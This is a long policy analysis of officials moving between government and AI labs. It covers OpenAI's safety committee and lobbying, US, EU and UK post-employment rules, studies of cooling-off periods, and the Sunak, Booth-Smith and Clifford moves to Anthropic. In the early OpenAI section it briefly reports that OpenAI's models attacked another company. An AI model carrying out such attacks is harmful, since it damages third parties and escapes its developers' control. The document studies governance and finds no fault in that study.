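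The law may explain the difference. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, so its lawyers had good reason to put as little in it as they could. Any large developer would have felt the same pressure, with or without a former official in charge of policy, so the difference may not be due to O'Leary, who had arrived a few months earlier. OpenAI has also kept the stricter framework in force, and applied it when it slowed Astra.

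OpenAI has been less careful to keep that framework up to date. It promised to review the framework at least once a year, but had not revised it for 17 months when Not For Private Gain was published. OpenAI was also meant to set out safeguards for models with critical abilities before any model reached that level. Instead, it classed Astra as critical and then worked out the safeguards as it went along. In August, OpenAI said it would update the framework.

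OpenAI's safety staff have changed repeatedly. The company formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after it dismantled a team that worked on AI safety (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained when he left that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, at first sat on the committee meant to oversee the company's safety. Nakasone joined it in June.

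In September 2024, OpenAI made its safety committee independent under Kolter, without Altman, and said the committee could delay releases. This was a real improvement, and it came three months after Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined the committee. But it followed a 90-day review that OpenAI had ordered when it set up the committee, before he joined. He may have argued for the change or had nothing to do with it.

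More people left in 2026. In July, OpenAI said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave that month (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). David Robinson, who led the safety team's work on transparency, resigned in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports both his departure and OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

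Robinson's account deserves more weight than a new recruit's first statement, but it is still one person's judgement. He resigned within days of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, which suggests a lab can cancel one unsafe model and still work too fast in general.

### Lobbying

Policy recruits' work is closer to lobbying than to model testing, so lobbying is a useful check on what hiring them signals. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about 60% more, even though it had hired fewer of the officials on the group's list.

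The Revolving Door Project describes OpenAI as pushing hard for federal law to override state AI laws, while The Information reported that Anthropic opposed a proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Both companies pressed for faster federal permits for data centres. Whether lobbying helps safety depends on the bill, and spending totals don't show what a company wanted. Someone judging a lab would therefore learn more from its letters to legislators than from its spending or the number of former officials it employs.

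OpenAI lobbied against California's frontier AI law in 2025. Between then and August 2026, it hired O'Leary and Ball, and its models attacked another company. That August, it asked the state to go further and require developers to monitor new models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports another explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argues that the rules would protect OpenAI from competition because large labs can afford this kind of monitoring more easily than small ones, though he thinks the rules may also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned that small companies could struggle with the cost of state rules. Its request might be more convincing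 if it were not also asking Washington to override state laws.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, agreed to merge their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on chatbots, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reports. O'Leary's hire became public four days later, so she can't have produced the compromise unless she was already advising the company.

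Christiano's committee may have no say over any of this. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, according to Not For Private Gain, so it is unclear whether the company must put its mission before profit when it lobbies on a safety bill.

### Outside reviews

METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic. It published the first independent findings on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, before Christiano joined the board. If METR reviewed OpenAI now, his earlier link to METR would be a more awkward conflict of interest.

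In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

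Letting in a reviewer who may publish criticism is a better sign than hiring an official, and Anthropic deserves some credit for it. The redactions reduce the review's value, because readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. There is no sign that a former official prompted either lab's decision to cooperate.

### Why the timing can't show cause

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after Christiano joined its board, but his arrival may not have been the reason. The company had already delayed models at the committee's request and slowed its work on the previous Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, it was also under pressure from state attorneys general, the press and its own staff, which could have led to both the appointment and the cancellation.

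The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Liddell, a former White House official, joined its board in February 2026, and two months later the company withheld Mythos. Hardly anyone would credit him with that decision, since the model's test results gave Anthropic an obvious reason to make it. Christiano's expertise makes a similar story about OpenAI sound more plausible, but the timing is no stronger as evidence.

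When a lab hires many officials, some will join shortly before a safety decision by coincidence. Suppose OpenAI's 22 recruits from the Biden administration had joined at random times between late January 2025 and mid-August 2026, a little more than one a month. For any safety decision in that period, the chance that at least one of them had joined in the previous month would be about 70%, and the chance for the previous two months would be about 90%. Anyone who wanted to praise or accuse the lab by linking a decision to a recent recruit could nearly always find one.

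Comparing labs doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in too many ways and outsiders know more about some than others. Much of the evidence on OpenAI's committee comes from a lawsuit and the company's agreements with two states. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have not had to reveal as much about who can stop a release, but that is not evidence that they are safer or more reckless.

Better records from OpenAI would help most. Under its restructuring, the company must publish an annual report on its mission. Not For Private Gain calls for that report to explain when the committee delayed or stopped a model, what it knew about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, and what staff it has. If the committee's minutes showed that Christiano objected to a release managers wanted and that they then cancelled it, outsiders would have direct evidence that his appointment made a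 difference.

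## Do cooling-off periods and similar rules work?

Governments use several kinds of rules to limit the harm when officials join companies they dealt with in office. Each kind addresses a different problem, so a rule can work as intended and still not address the main problem with a particular hire.

| Rule | What it should stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on taking certain jobs | Jobs as rewards for favours | Rewards that arrive after the ban ends |
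| Ban on contacting former colleagues | Use of friendships to get gentler treatment | Advice to whoever makes the contact instead |
| Lifetime ban on switching sides in a case | Use of inside knowledge against the government in that case | New cases involving the same company |
| Recusal during job talks | Favours to a likely employer | Favours before the talks begin |
| Disclosure of job moves | Secret arrangements | Open arrangements that nobody challenges |
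| Limits on staff arriving from industry | Favours to a former employer | Habits and assumptions shared with the whole industry |

Rules that start when an official leaves can't undo favours the official has already done, and Katic and Kim's research on crop approvals suggests that such favours occur. A ban on taking the job may deter these favours by delaying the reward, but a ban on contact hardly affects them.

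### What US law covers

The main US law is 18 U.S.C. 207, a criminal statute. Its seven restrictions limit what a former official can do for a new employer. None of them stops anyone from accepting a job, as an archived government guide, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, points out. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains how the restrictions apply in that department, which houses CAISI.

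The one-year cooling-off period for senior staff now applies to those with base pay of at least $197,220. Even asking their old agency for a meeting on a new employer's behalf can break it. Former officials of any rank may never represent someone before the federal government on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if they worked on it personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not do so on such matters that were under their responsibility in their last year in government, including any from which they had recused themselves. Breaking these rules can lead to up to five years in prison.

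The one-year ban covers only the person's own agency, and Commerce treats NIST as separate from its other bureaus. A former senior CAISI official whose job did not require Senate confirmation could therefore approach the bureau that controls exports of AI chips the day after leaving. The official could also approach the NSA, which runs the classified assessments of AI models.

Staff below the pay threshold have no general cooling-off period, according to the Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026). Most model testers probably belong to this group, because the ordinary federal pay scale, before local supplements, tops out well below the threshold. Only the bans tied to particular matters would apply to them. A test of one lab's model probably counts as such a matter, but a testing standard for all developers probably doesn't. It is less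 clear whether the lab's next model would be a new matter. If it would, the "lifetime" ban might have a practical effect for only a few months.

The largest gap in the rules is that they allow advice behind the scenes. A former official can plan a lab's approach to the agency, draft its letter and coach the colleague who attends the meeting. The official must not reveal non-public information, but the government would struggle to find out if they did. Congress could have closed this gap, since the same law bars former senior officials for one year from even advising a foreign government on how to influence US officials.

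The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, used to go further by making some former staff seek clearance before they worked on certain matters, but it dropped that system in September 2026. In its *Rules of Practice* (2026), the agency argued that lawyers' professional rules generally prevent them from helping behind the scenes on matters they had handled in government. That is a fair point about lawyers, but engineers who test AI models have no comparable licence that they could lose for giving such help.

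A pay threshold can also exempt people by accident. In 2025 the threshold rose to $191,944, but a cap held political appointees' pay at $191,900, according to the Treasury Department. Some senior political appointees could therefore avoid the one-year ban because their pay was $44 below the threshold.

Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* notes that federal officials must recuse themselves from matters involving a company while they are negotiating a job with it. This rule comes closest to addressing the favours that Katic and Kim describe. But an official who hopes for an offer may start helping the company long before anyone mentions a job.

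### Pledges that presidents can cancel

Several presidents have made their political appointees sign stricter ethics pledges. Under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 13989* (2021), senior appointees agreed not to contact their old agency for two years after leaving, instead of the usual one year. They also agreed that for one year they would not help others make lobbying contacts they were barred from making themselves, which partly closed the gap that allowed behind-the-scenes advice. Appointees from industry had to stay out of matters involving a former employer or client for two years. The pledge did not cover career civil servants, so it would not have applied to many technical staff.

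President Trump revoked the Biden pledge. *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse* (Headley, 2026) reported in February that Trump had not replaced it, although as a candidate he had promised to ban officials from joining companies they regulated. No new pledge appears to have followed. Trump's first administration had imposed a five-year lobbying ban, which he ended as he left office in 2021. Such pledges are a weak deterrent because an appointee can hope that a president will cancel the restriction before it affects them.

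The end of the Biden pledge also removed its extra limits on people who arrive from industry. General ethics rules still restrict officials with a financial interest in a decision, but agencies have to apply them. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* reports that more than one in four of Trump's senior appointees there have apparent conflicts of interest. Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* argues that agency ethics offices have become much less effective since his second term began. Both groups are advocacy organisations, and an apparent conflict doesn't prove that anyone did a favour.

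The lapses that Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found at the SEC concerned a former employer's clients, so recusal from the employer's own business would not have prevented them either.

### The EU can block a job

Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. It has 30 working days to decide, and if it doesn't reply, the person can take the job. The institution should also generally bar former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues, for a year after leaving, on matters they handled in their last three years.

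Former European commissioners may not lobby the Commission on matters from their own portfolio for two years, or three years for a former president. They must also give notice of new jobs. The Commission could stop an AI Office investigator from joining a lab, which US law would rarely do. This protection depends on how often the Commission is willing to refuse such moves.

### Electricity prices after states passed limits

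State utility commissions in the United States set the prices electricity companies can charge. A commissioner who hopes to work for a utility has a reason to allow higher prices, so limits on later jobs should bring prices down. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, tested this with data from 1960 to 1996, when many states introduced such limits. They compared price changes in states that had adopted a law with those in states that had not over the same years, adjusting for differences in fuel costs, income, population and politics.

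The comparison is reasonable because the timing of the laws probably didn't depend on electricity prices. The laws applied to large parts of each state's workforce and hardly ever mentioned utility commissioners, which suggests that legislators were trying to clean up government in general.

Law and Long found no significant effect on residential, commercial or industrial prices across all the years after adoption. When they examined each year separately, they found that industrial prices were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. This temporary fall may be smaller than it seems, because industrial prices in these states were already about 4% lower in the year before the law, although that gap could be due to chance. Measured from that year, the fall was about 1% to 5%.

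Law and Long suggest that commissioners could hold prices down only until utilities needed to pass on rising costs. Utilities may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Law and Long conclude that the laws "do not do much, at least with respect to electricity prices".

This is better evidence about weak limits than about strict ones. Law and Long also traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, and only 11% had faced a ban on working for utilities they regulated. A law that only bars former commissioners from working on their old cases leaves most of the reward for leniency in place. A commissioner could also favour a utility in ways that don't involve prices, such as overlooking poor maintenance.

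A more recent study by Brancaccio and Kang, on the municipal bonds that local governments use to borrow money, found an effect on officials' decisions. Once states restricted the jobs that officials who help issue these bonds could take after leaving government, the bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks that sell them had less influence over their design. A rule aimed at a particular group of officials may work better than a general one, but two studies of such different markets aren't enough to establish that.

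### Do former officials lobby less?

The best evidence on lobbying limits comes from state legislators. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) compared 40 states that had adopted limits at different times and ten that had none. To see who became a lobbyist, they matched former legislators with lobbying registrations, which were available for every state from 2006.

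Before the laws, 6.1% of former legislators registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office. The laws reduced this by 3.9 percentage points, or 64%. The share who registered within two years, previously 9.4%, fell by 5.4 points, or 57%. These figures imply that registrations in the second year alone fell from 3.3% of former legislators to 1.8%. Second-year registrations should have risen if people had waited for a one-year ban to end, although some states' bans last two years.

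The laws therefore seem to keep many former legislators out of registered lobbying, at least for a while. They may do less to reduce former legislators' influence, because someone who quietly advises a lobbying firm may never register.

Lengthening an existing cooling-off period appears to achieve less than introducing one. Strickland's *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (2020) found that longer periods had little or no effect on how many former state legislators became lobbyists. Similarly, in Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao's model, doubling the one-year limit for federal staff hardly changed how lenient they were.

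Studies can also exaggerate the effect of a limit if officials can choose whether it applies to them. Congress strengthened enforcement of its one-year limit in 2007. The limit covers staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500 since 2009. Cain and Drutman found that these staff became less likely to move quickly into lobbying than colleagues who earned slightly less. But Wirsching pointed out that staff could move below the salary threshold, and found that doing so more than doubled their chance of becoming a lobbyist right after leaving.

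An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 staff above the line plan to become lobbyists, as do 10 of 100 below it. When the limit takes effect, 10 of the 20 take a pay cut to get below the line. The same 30 people still become lobbyists, but the limit looks effective because the share who do so falls from 20% to 11% above the line and rises from 10% to 18% below it.

Staff who moved below the line also brought in more revenue in their first year as lobbyists than those subject to the limit. This suggests that clients pay for immediate access, and that the limit reduces a former official's value when it applies. Law and Long describe a similar finding by Gely and Zardkoohi, who looked at the share prices of companies with links to new members of the US cabinet. The shares did unusually well under Presidents Carter, Reagan and Bush, but not under President Clinton, who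 had tightened the limits on later jobs. Because Clinton was the only president in the study with the tighter limits, something else about his appointees or policies might explain the difference.

### What the limits cost

Limits on post-government jobs can discourage people from entering government. In the states that Fisman and colleagues studied, the average number of new candidates per race fell by 0.14 from 0.92, or about 15%. The share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay away, perhaps because people with strong political convictions care less about what they can earn after leaving office. The evidence on candidates' education was mixed.

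Testers don't stand for election, but they have better-paid alternatives than most legislators. When the FTC dropped its clearance system, one reason it gave was that the system had made economists and technologists harder to hire, because other agencies had no such rule. It published no figures to support this. If the agency is right, an AI testing body with unusually strict limits would lose recruits to other parts of government as well as to labs.

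The effect on how long people stay depends on the rule. Fisman and colleagues found that cooling-off periods made sitting legislators more likely to seek re-election, since leaving became less attractive. Law and Long found the opposite among utility commissioners. Commissioners barred by law from working on their old cases served about three years less than others, compared with an average of under seven years. They were also much less likely to take a private-sector job. The sample is small, but these commissioners plausibly left earlier because each additional case reduced the work they could do later. A tester whose restrictions grew with every model they examined would have the same reason to leave early.

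Cooling-off periods also deprive companies of expertise. Krishnan and colleagues found some evidence that former inspectors help audit firms serve their riskiest clients better, and a ban on hiring them would remove that benefit along with any favours. An AI lab could be left with a security flaw that nobody there knows how to find.

### Matching the rule to the move

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, argue that these costs are a reason not to treat all moves alike. US law varies its limits for executive-branch staff by seniority, but not by agency or by the job someone takes next. Eckstein and colleagues would make the limits stricter where regulatory capture is a greater concern, and would consider special limits on moves within the same industry. They would also take account of the new role, because former regulators who become chief compliance officers, for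 example, may bring both unusually useful expertise and unusually close ties to the agency.

They also want agencies to record where their former staff go, how senior they were and how long they waited. Companies could disclose the same information about their leaders, and could decline to hire people who very recently held senior posts at their main regulator. A lab could adopt that hiring policy without a new law, but it would have to turn away some of the people best able to test its models.

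The proposal partly judges concern by how many people leave an agency for large companies, which is a weak measure. A big department will produce many such moves even if few are harmful, while a small testing body may produce only two or three that matter a great deal. Eckstein and colleagues accept that it is too early to say firmly which sectors suffer most. Companies also choose their own job titles, so if the law treated safety staff more leniently than lobbyists, a lab could call its lobbyist a safety adviser, much as congressional staff adjusted their pay. The rules would need to restrict particular activities, whatever the person's title.

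If a lab hires a CAISI tester for its security team mainly for the tester's skill, a long job ban would waste that skill. But the tester may also know the agency's private test questions and the weaknesses of rival models. A suitable rule would let the tester take the job but not help the lab prepare for the agency's tests until the agency had replaced the ones the tester knew. The agency should also have someone else check the tester's recent reports on that lab, since any favour to the lab probably came before the move. A contact ban need not stop the tester from warning former colleagues about a flaw, because US law already lets former officials pass on purely factual information.

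A policy adviser who joins a lab's government relations team may know little that is secret, but can get officials to return calls and knows which arguments will persuade a minister. Banning the adviser from taking the job would be excessive. A ban on contacting officials fits well if it also covers helping other people lobby, as the Biden pledge did, and applies to every agency that makes AI policy. The current one-year US ban meets neither condition.

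Stricter limits make most sense for enforcers, such as an AI Office investigator who has been examining a lab. The investigator knows the evidence and could have weakened the case in return for a job. This makes it easier to justify temporarily banning the investigator from joining that lab and permanently banning them from helping with the case, even behind the scenes. The temporary ban could cover only companies the person had investigated in the previous year or two, leaving the rest of the industry open. But there are only a few frontier labs, so an investigator who had worked on several cases might be barred from nearly all of them.

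### How long should a limit last in AI?

A fixed period of one or two years may be too long for some purposes and too short for others. Inside knowledge can become outdated within months, as labs release new models and testers write new questions, but contacts usually last longer. In another study, covering seven decades of state politics, Strickland found that former legislators were worth less as lobbyists when more of their old colleagues had left. This suggests that the value of contacts depends more on how many former colleagues remain than on how much time has passed.

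For the invented figures below, we assume that inside knowledge loses half its value every four months and that a fifth of the remaining colleagues leave each year.

| Time since leaving | Value of inside knowledge | Former colleagues still at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 89% |
| 1 year | 13% | 80% |
| 2 years | 2% | 64% |
| 5 years | Almost none | 33% |

On these assumptions, most of the inside knowledge is out of date after a one-year limit, but four-fifths of the contacts are still in place. A second year adds little protection for secrets and only modest protection against the use of contacts. It would also keep a tester away from frontier models for another year, and much of their technical skill might be out of date by then.

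How quickly a former official's contacts and inside knowledge lose value will differ between agencies. CAISI has changed leaders repeatedly in 2026, so contacts there may lose value quickly, although people who move to other government posts can remain useful. Some secrets also stay valuable, such as a security weakness that a rival lab has never fixed. Eckstein and colleagues' data on job moves give little support for very long cooling-off periods. At least 37% of the former officials in their sample joined their current company within two years of leaving government, while only 17.5% did so after three to six years. But those figures cover directors and executives of large companies, not technical staff.

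Separate limits on lobbying and test preparation would make more sense. A ban on lobbying former colleagues could last two years or more, because a technical recruit could still do most of a lab's work. A ban on test preparation could end once the agency has replaced its private tests, which would give the agency a reason to replace them promptly.

If a government also wants testers to wait before joining a lab, it could keep paying them in the meantime. Suppose ten testers, each earning $200,000 a year, left CAISI in a year and had to wait six months. Paying them would cost $1 million, a tenth of the centre's annual budget.

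## How did the rules hold up when officials joined AI labs?

The United Kingdom offers some of the best evidence because the advice on two moves to Anthropic and official letters about a third are public. The three people are Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024; Liam Booth-Smith, former chief of staff at 10 Downing Street; and Matt Clifford, who chaired a public research agency. None of them tested AI models for the government, so their cases are a better guide to moves by policy-makers than by technical staff.

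### Rules without penalties

The UK's Business Appointment Rules apply to ministers, civil servants and other Crown servants who take jobs after leaving government. According to Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, they date from 1975 and address three risks: that the job might be a reward for past favours, that the employer might benefit from confidential information, and that the recruit might exploit contacts in government. Transparency International UK (2026), an anti-corruption group, notes that the rules have not been overhauled since 2012.

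Until October 2025, former ministers and the most senior officials took their cases to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which could recommend conditions on a job. The Ministerial Code told ministers to follow ACOBA's advice, but a prime minister can't sack someone who has already left, and ACOBA had no power to punish anyone. In *The UK Allows Former Politicians To Break Lobbying Rules With Impunity* (Mortimer, 2026), Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, gave the example of Boris Johnson, who took a job at the Daily Mail in 2023 without going through the process properly and dismissed the criticism. Civil Service World's *Pickles urges three immediate reforms to post-government jobs regulation* reports that ACOBA's own chair, Eric Pickles, had complained of "no demonstrable consequences or tangible deterrent".

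Departments handled less senior staff themselves. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's management of the Business Appointment Rules* (2017) found that no department could be sure its former civil servants had followed the rules, which apply for up to two years after they leave. Most departments thought the former staff were responsible for their own compliance. A UK AISI tester would probably count as less senior staff, so the weakest monitoring may apply to the people who know most about how the government tests AI models.

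The government abolished ACOBA on 13 October 2025. It had announced that the Civil Service Commission would take over for officials and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards for ministers. Mortimer counts eight bodies that now share the work without central coordination, including the intelligence agencies and the Scottish and Welsh governments. The Civil Service Commission will also audit how departments apply the rules. This could fix the problem the National Audit Office found, if the audits check what people do after they leave.

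The change also brought a small financial penalty. Ministers normally receive three months' salary when they leave office. According to the UK government's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across the public sector*, those who seriously break the Business Appointment Rules will be asked to repay it. Ministers who served for less than six months no longer receive the payment, so they would have nothing to repay. The penalty doesn't apply to civil servants.

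### Sunak and Booth-Smith join Anthropic

Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. As prime minister he had organised the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, which works with Anthropic to evaluate its models. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on his appointment addresses each of the three risks.

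ACOBA did not think Sunak's job at Anthropic could reasonably be seen as a reward. Sunak said he had never met the company one-to-one, though he had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a round table in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and the company's agreements with the government came after he left office.

This approach works well for a contract or a fine, but it can miss a favour to a whole industry. There are so few frontier labs that any one of them can gain a lot from a decision that applies to all. In March 2023, Sunak's government published a white paper on a "pro-innovation approach" to AI regulation, which affected every lab. ACOBA accepted that his policies could have benefited companies like Anthropic, though there is no evidence that he chose those policies with a job in mind.

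ACOBA was more concerned about what Sunak knew. Fourteen months had passed since he left office, the government had changed, and AI had advanced quickly. ACOBA thought this made his information less useful to Anthropic, but that it would be hard to show that all of it was out of date. The change of government probably reduced the value of his contacts less than ACOBA implied, since it replaced ministers and their political advisers but left most civil servants in place.

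The third risk was that Anthropic would gain unfair access to government. Sunak said his role was like working in an internal think tank and would involve no lobbying. ACOBA still thought that any contact he initiated with the government on Anthropic's behalf would look like lobbying.

It therefore set five conditions. Sunak could not use confidential information from his time in office, and this condition has no end date. The other four applied for two years from his last day as a minister:

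- He could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, or use his contacts in government to give it an unfair advantage.
- He could not advise Anthropic on bids for UK government work or on contracts relating to it.
- He could advise only on strategy, the economy and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister.
- He could not initiate any contact with the UK government or its agencies on Anthropic's behalf.

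These conditions cover some of the behind-the-scenes advice that US law mostly allows. But they didn't cover much of Sunak's time at Anthropic. The limits ran for two years from the day he left office, 5 July 2024, so they expired in early July 2026, about nine months after ACOBA published its advice. Parliamentary rules separately ban him from paid lobbying while he is an MP.

Sunak said he would donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up, though ACOBA did not require this. The donation weakens the suspicion that he took the job for money, but it doesn't affect what Anthropic could gain from his knowledge and reputation.

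Booth-Smith had joined Anthropic a few months earlier. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case treats the risk that the job was a reward as limited, partly because he had answered an advertisement and competed for the job. He had attended the May 2023 round table only as an observer and said he had not spoken to anyone from Anthropic there.

| | Rishi Sunak | Liam Booth-Smith |
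|---|---|---|
| Job at Anthropic | Part-time senior adviser | Full-time role in external affairs |
| How it came about | Anthropic contacted him | He applied for an advertised job |
| Time since leaving government | 14 months | More than 11 months |
| Contact with the UK government for Anthropic | None that he initiated | None, unless the government initiated it |
| Policy advice | Only on strategy, the economy and geopolitics | None on policies he had worked on |
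| Contacts in other governments and organisations | No separate limit | No lobbying contacts made in office to win business |

ACOBA was stricter with Booth-Smith than with Sunak in one important way. It barred him from using contacts he had made in office to win business in Europe, because his job involved approaching organisations there. In practice, the two men faced much the same limits on contact with the UK government. Booth-Smith's ban looks stricter, but ACOBA explained that he could respond if the government contacted him first.

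Both could also help Anthropic in ways the conditions did not cover. Booth-Smith's job included helping the company develop policy on powerful AI models. He could not advise on policies he had handled at Downing Street, but he could use his general understanding of how a government makes decisions. No rule could easily prevent this without barring him from the job.

The case of George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016 and now works for OpenAI, shows another limit of the rules. They covered him for two years after he left office, a period that ended long before OpenAI had anything to sell to the British government, but a former chancellor presumably still has useful contacts.

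### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford's case was harder because he planned to work for Anthropic and keep his public post. He had been the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. He had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and helped build the taskforce that became UK AISI.

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA has commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI companies. If he had stayed on as chair, he would have been chairing one of his new employer's customers.

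The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later gave MPs a timeline. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed the conflict of interest under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed terms that would let him stay at ARIA. He would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and other safeguards would prevent the company from benefiting from ARIA's information.

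Anthropic announced the job on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), points out that much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve.

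Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. According to The Next Web, nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. Anthropic said he had no role in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them.

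Clifford's resignation did not satisfy MPs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the business secretary the same day. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked whether officials had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, whether the government would publish their assessment, and whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies.

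McDonald answered Onwurah on 18 September. He defended the August terms, saying that they followed a proper assessment and that officials had kept it under review, as is standard practice. He also said he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how his newly formed department manages conflicts of interest. But he did not publish the assessment or say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. The government does not appear to have published a reply to Byrne.

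Clifford agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. He therefore held both jobs for about nine weeks. For most of that time, the terms were stricter than those officials had approved in August. He had to stay out of decisions that could help Anthropic indirectly by influencing the wider AI sector. ARIA could not enter any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

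The ban on partnerships was probably the most useful addition. Outsiders can check whether ARIA has signed a deal with Anthropic much more easily than whether someone influenced a decision after recusing himself, since his colleagues may already know what he thinks. The ban also disadvantaged Anthropic, whereas recusal mainly disadvantaged ARIA, which lost its chair's advice on some of its work.

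Even the stricter terms could not cover anything that happened before 31 July. McDonald did not say when Clifford and Anthropic first discussed a job, or whether ARIA made any decisions affecting the company after those talks began. Given Katic and Kim's evidence that favours can come shortly before a move, MPs had good reason to ask for those dates as well. A requirement to declare job talks when they begin would have helped more than any condition on Clifford's final two months.

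Publicity proved more effective than the department's private assessment. Officials had known about the job for a month and thought recusal was enough, but MPs objected within two days of the announcement. Their reaction suggests that the department gave too little weight to public confidence in ARIA, which its own stricter terms later tried to protect, though it doesn't prove that the officials were wrong, since MPs also respond to headlines. Publicity would be much less effective if a little-known tester moved, because MPs probably wouldn't write letters about it.

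Recusal also works better in some posts than others. A board member who owns shares in one biotechnology company can step aside when the company applies for a grant and still take part in most meetings. ARIA's chair had to help set priorities for an agency that funds a lot of AI research, so his conflict could arise in discussions that never mentioned Anthropic. Paul Christiano's recusal at CAISI avoids some of this problem because it covers every model evaluation.

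### Proposals for stronger rules

The government already had proposals for reform when Clifford resigned. In March 2026, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards watchdog, to review lobbying, jobs taken after leaving government, and financial disclosure. His request followed a scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom he had appointed ambassador to the United States. Durrant writes in *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life* that the commission published its report on 9 July with 37 recommendations.

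The commission wanted the government to modernise the rules on jobs officials take after leaving government and coordinate the bodies that apply them. It recommended a public register of people who seriously break the rules and the companies that employ them. It also asked the Cabinet Office to explore penalties, including for employers. Legal experts had advised that the rules would be unenforceable unless the government was willing to create criminal sanctions.

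Penalties for employers could change a lab's behaviour more than penalties for former ministers. A retired politician may want nothing further from the government, but a lab will usually want contracts, favourable rules and access to officials. The government could, for example, refuse contracts for a year to a company that knowingly let a recruit break the conditions. The lab would then have a reason to monitor whether its recruits comply.

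The commission hesitated to go further because legally enforceable rules might deter talented people from joining the public sector. In *The lobbying review* (2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption disagrees. It argues that naming rule-breakers probably won't deter them, and that the government shouldn't employ people whom fair and clear rules would put off. This is persuasive for ministers, who rarely take office for the sake of a later job, but less so for AI testers, whom labs can offer far more than the government pays. Testers may also object less to the penalty than to vague conditions that leave them unsure which work they can do.

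The lobbying recommendations may matter more for AI labs. Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, and the commission heard that these consultants account for 4% to 6% of lobbying. A lab's own staff don't have to register, even if they are former officials. The commission wants all lobbyists to register and record their communications with senior officials and political advisers as well as ministers. Outsiders could then check whether a former official had contacted the government during a ban.

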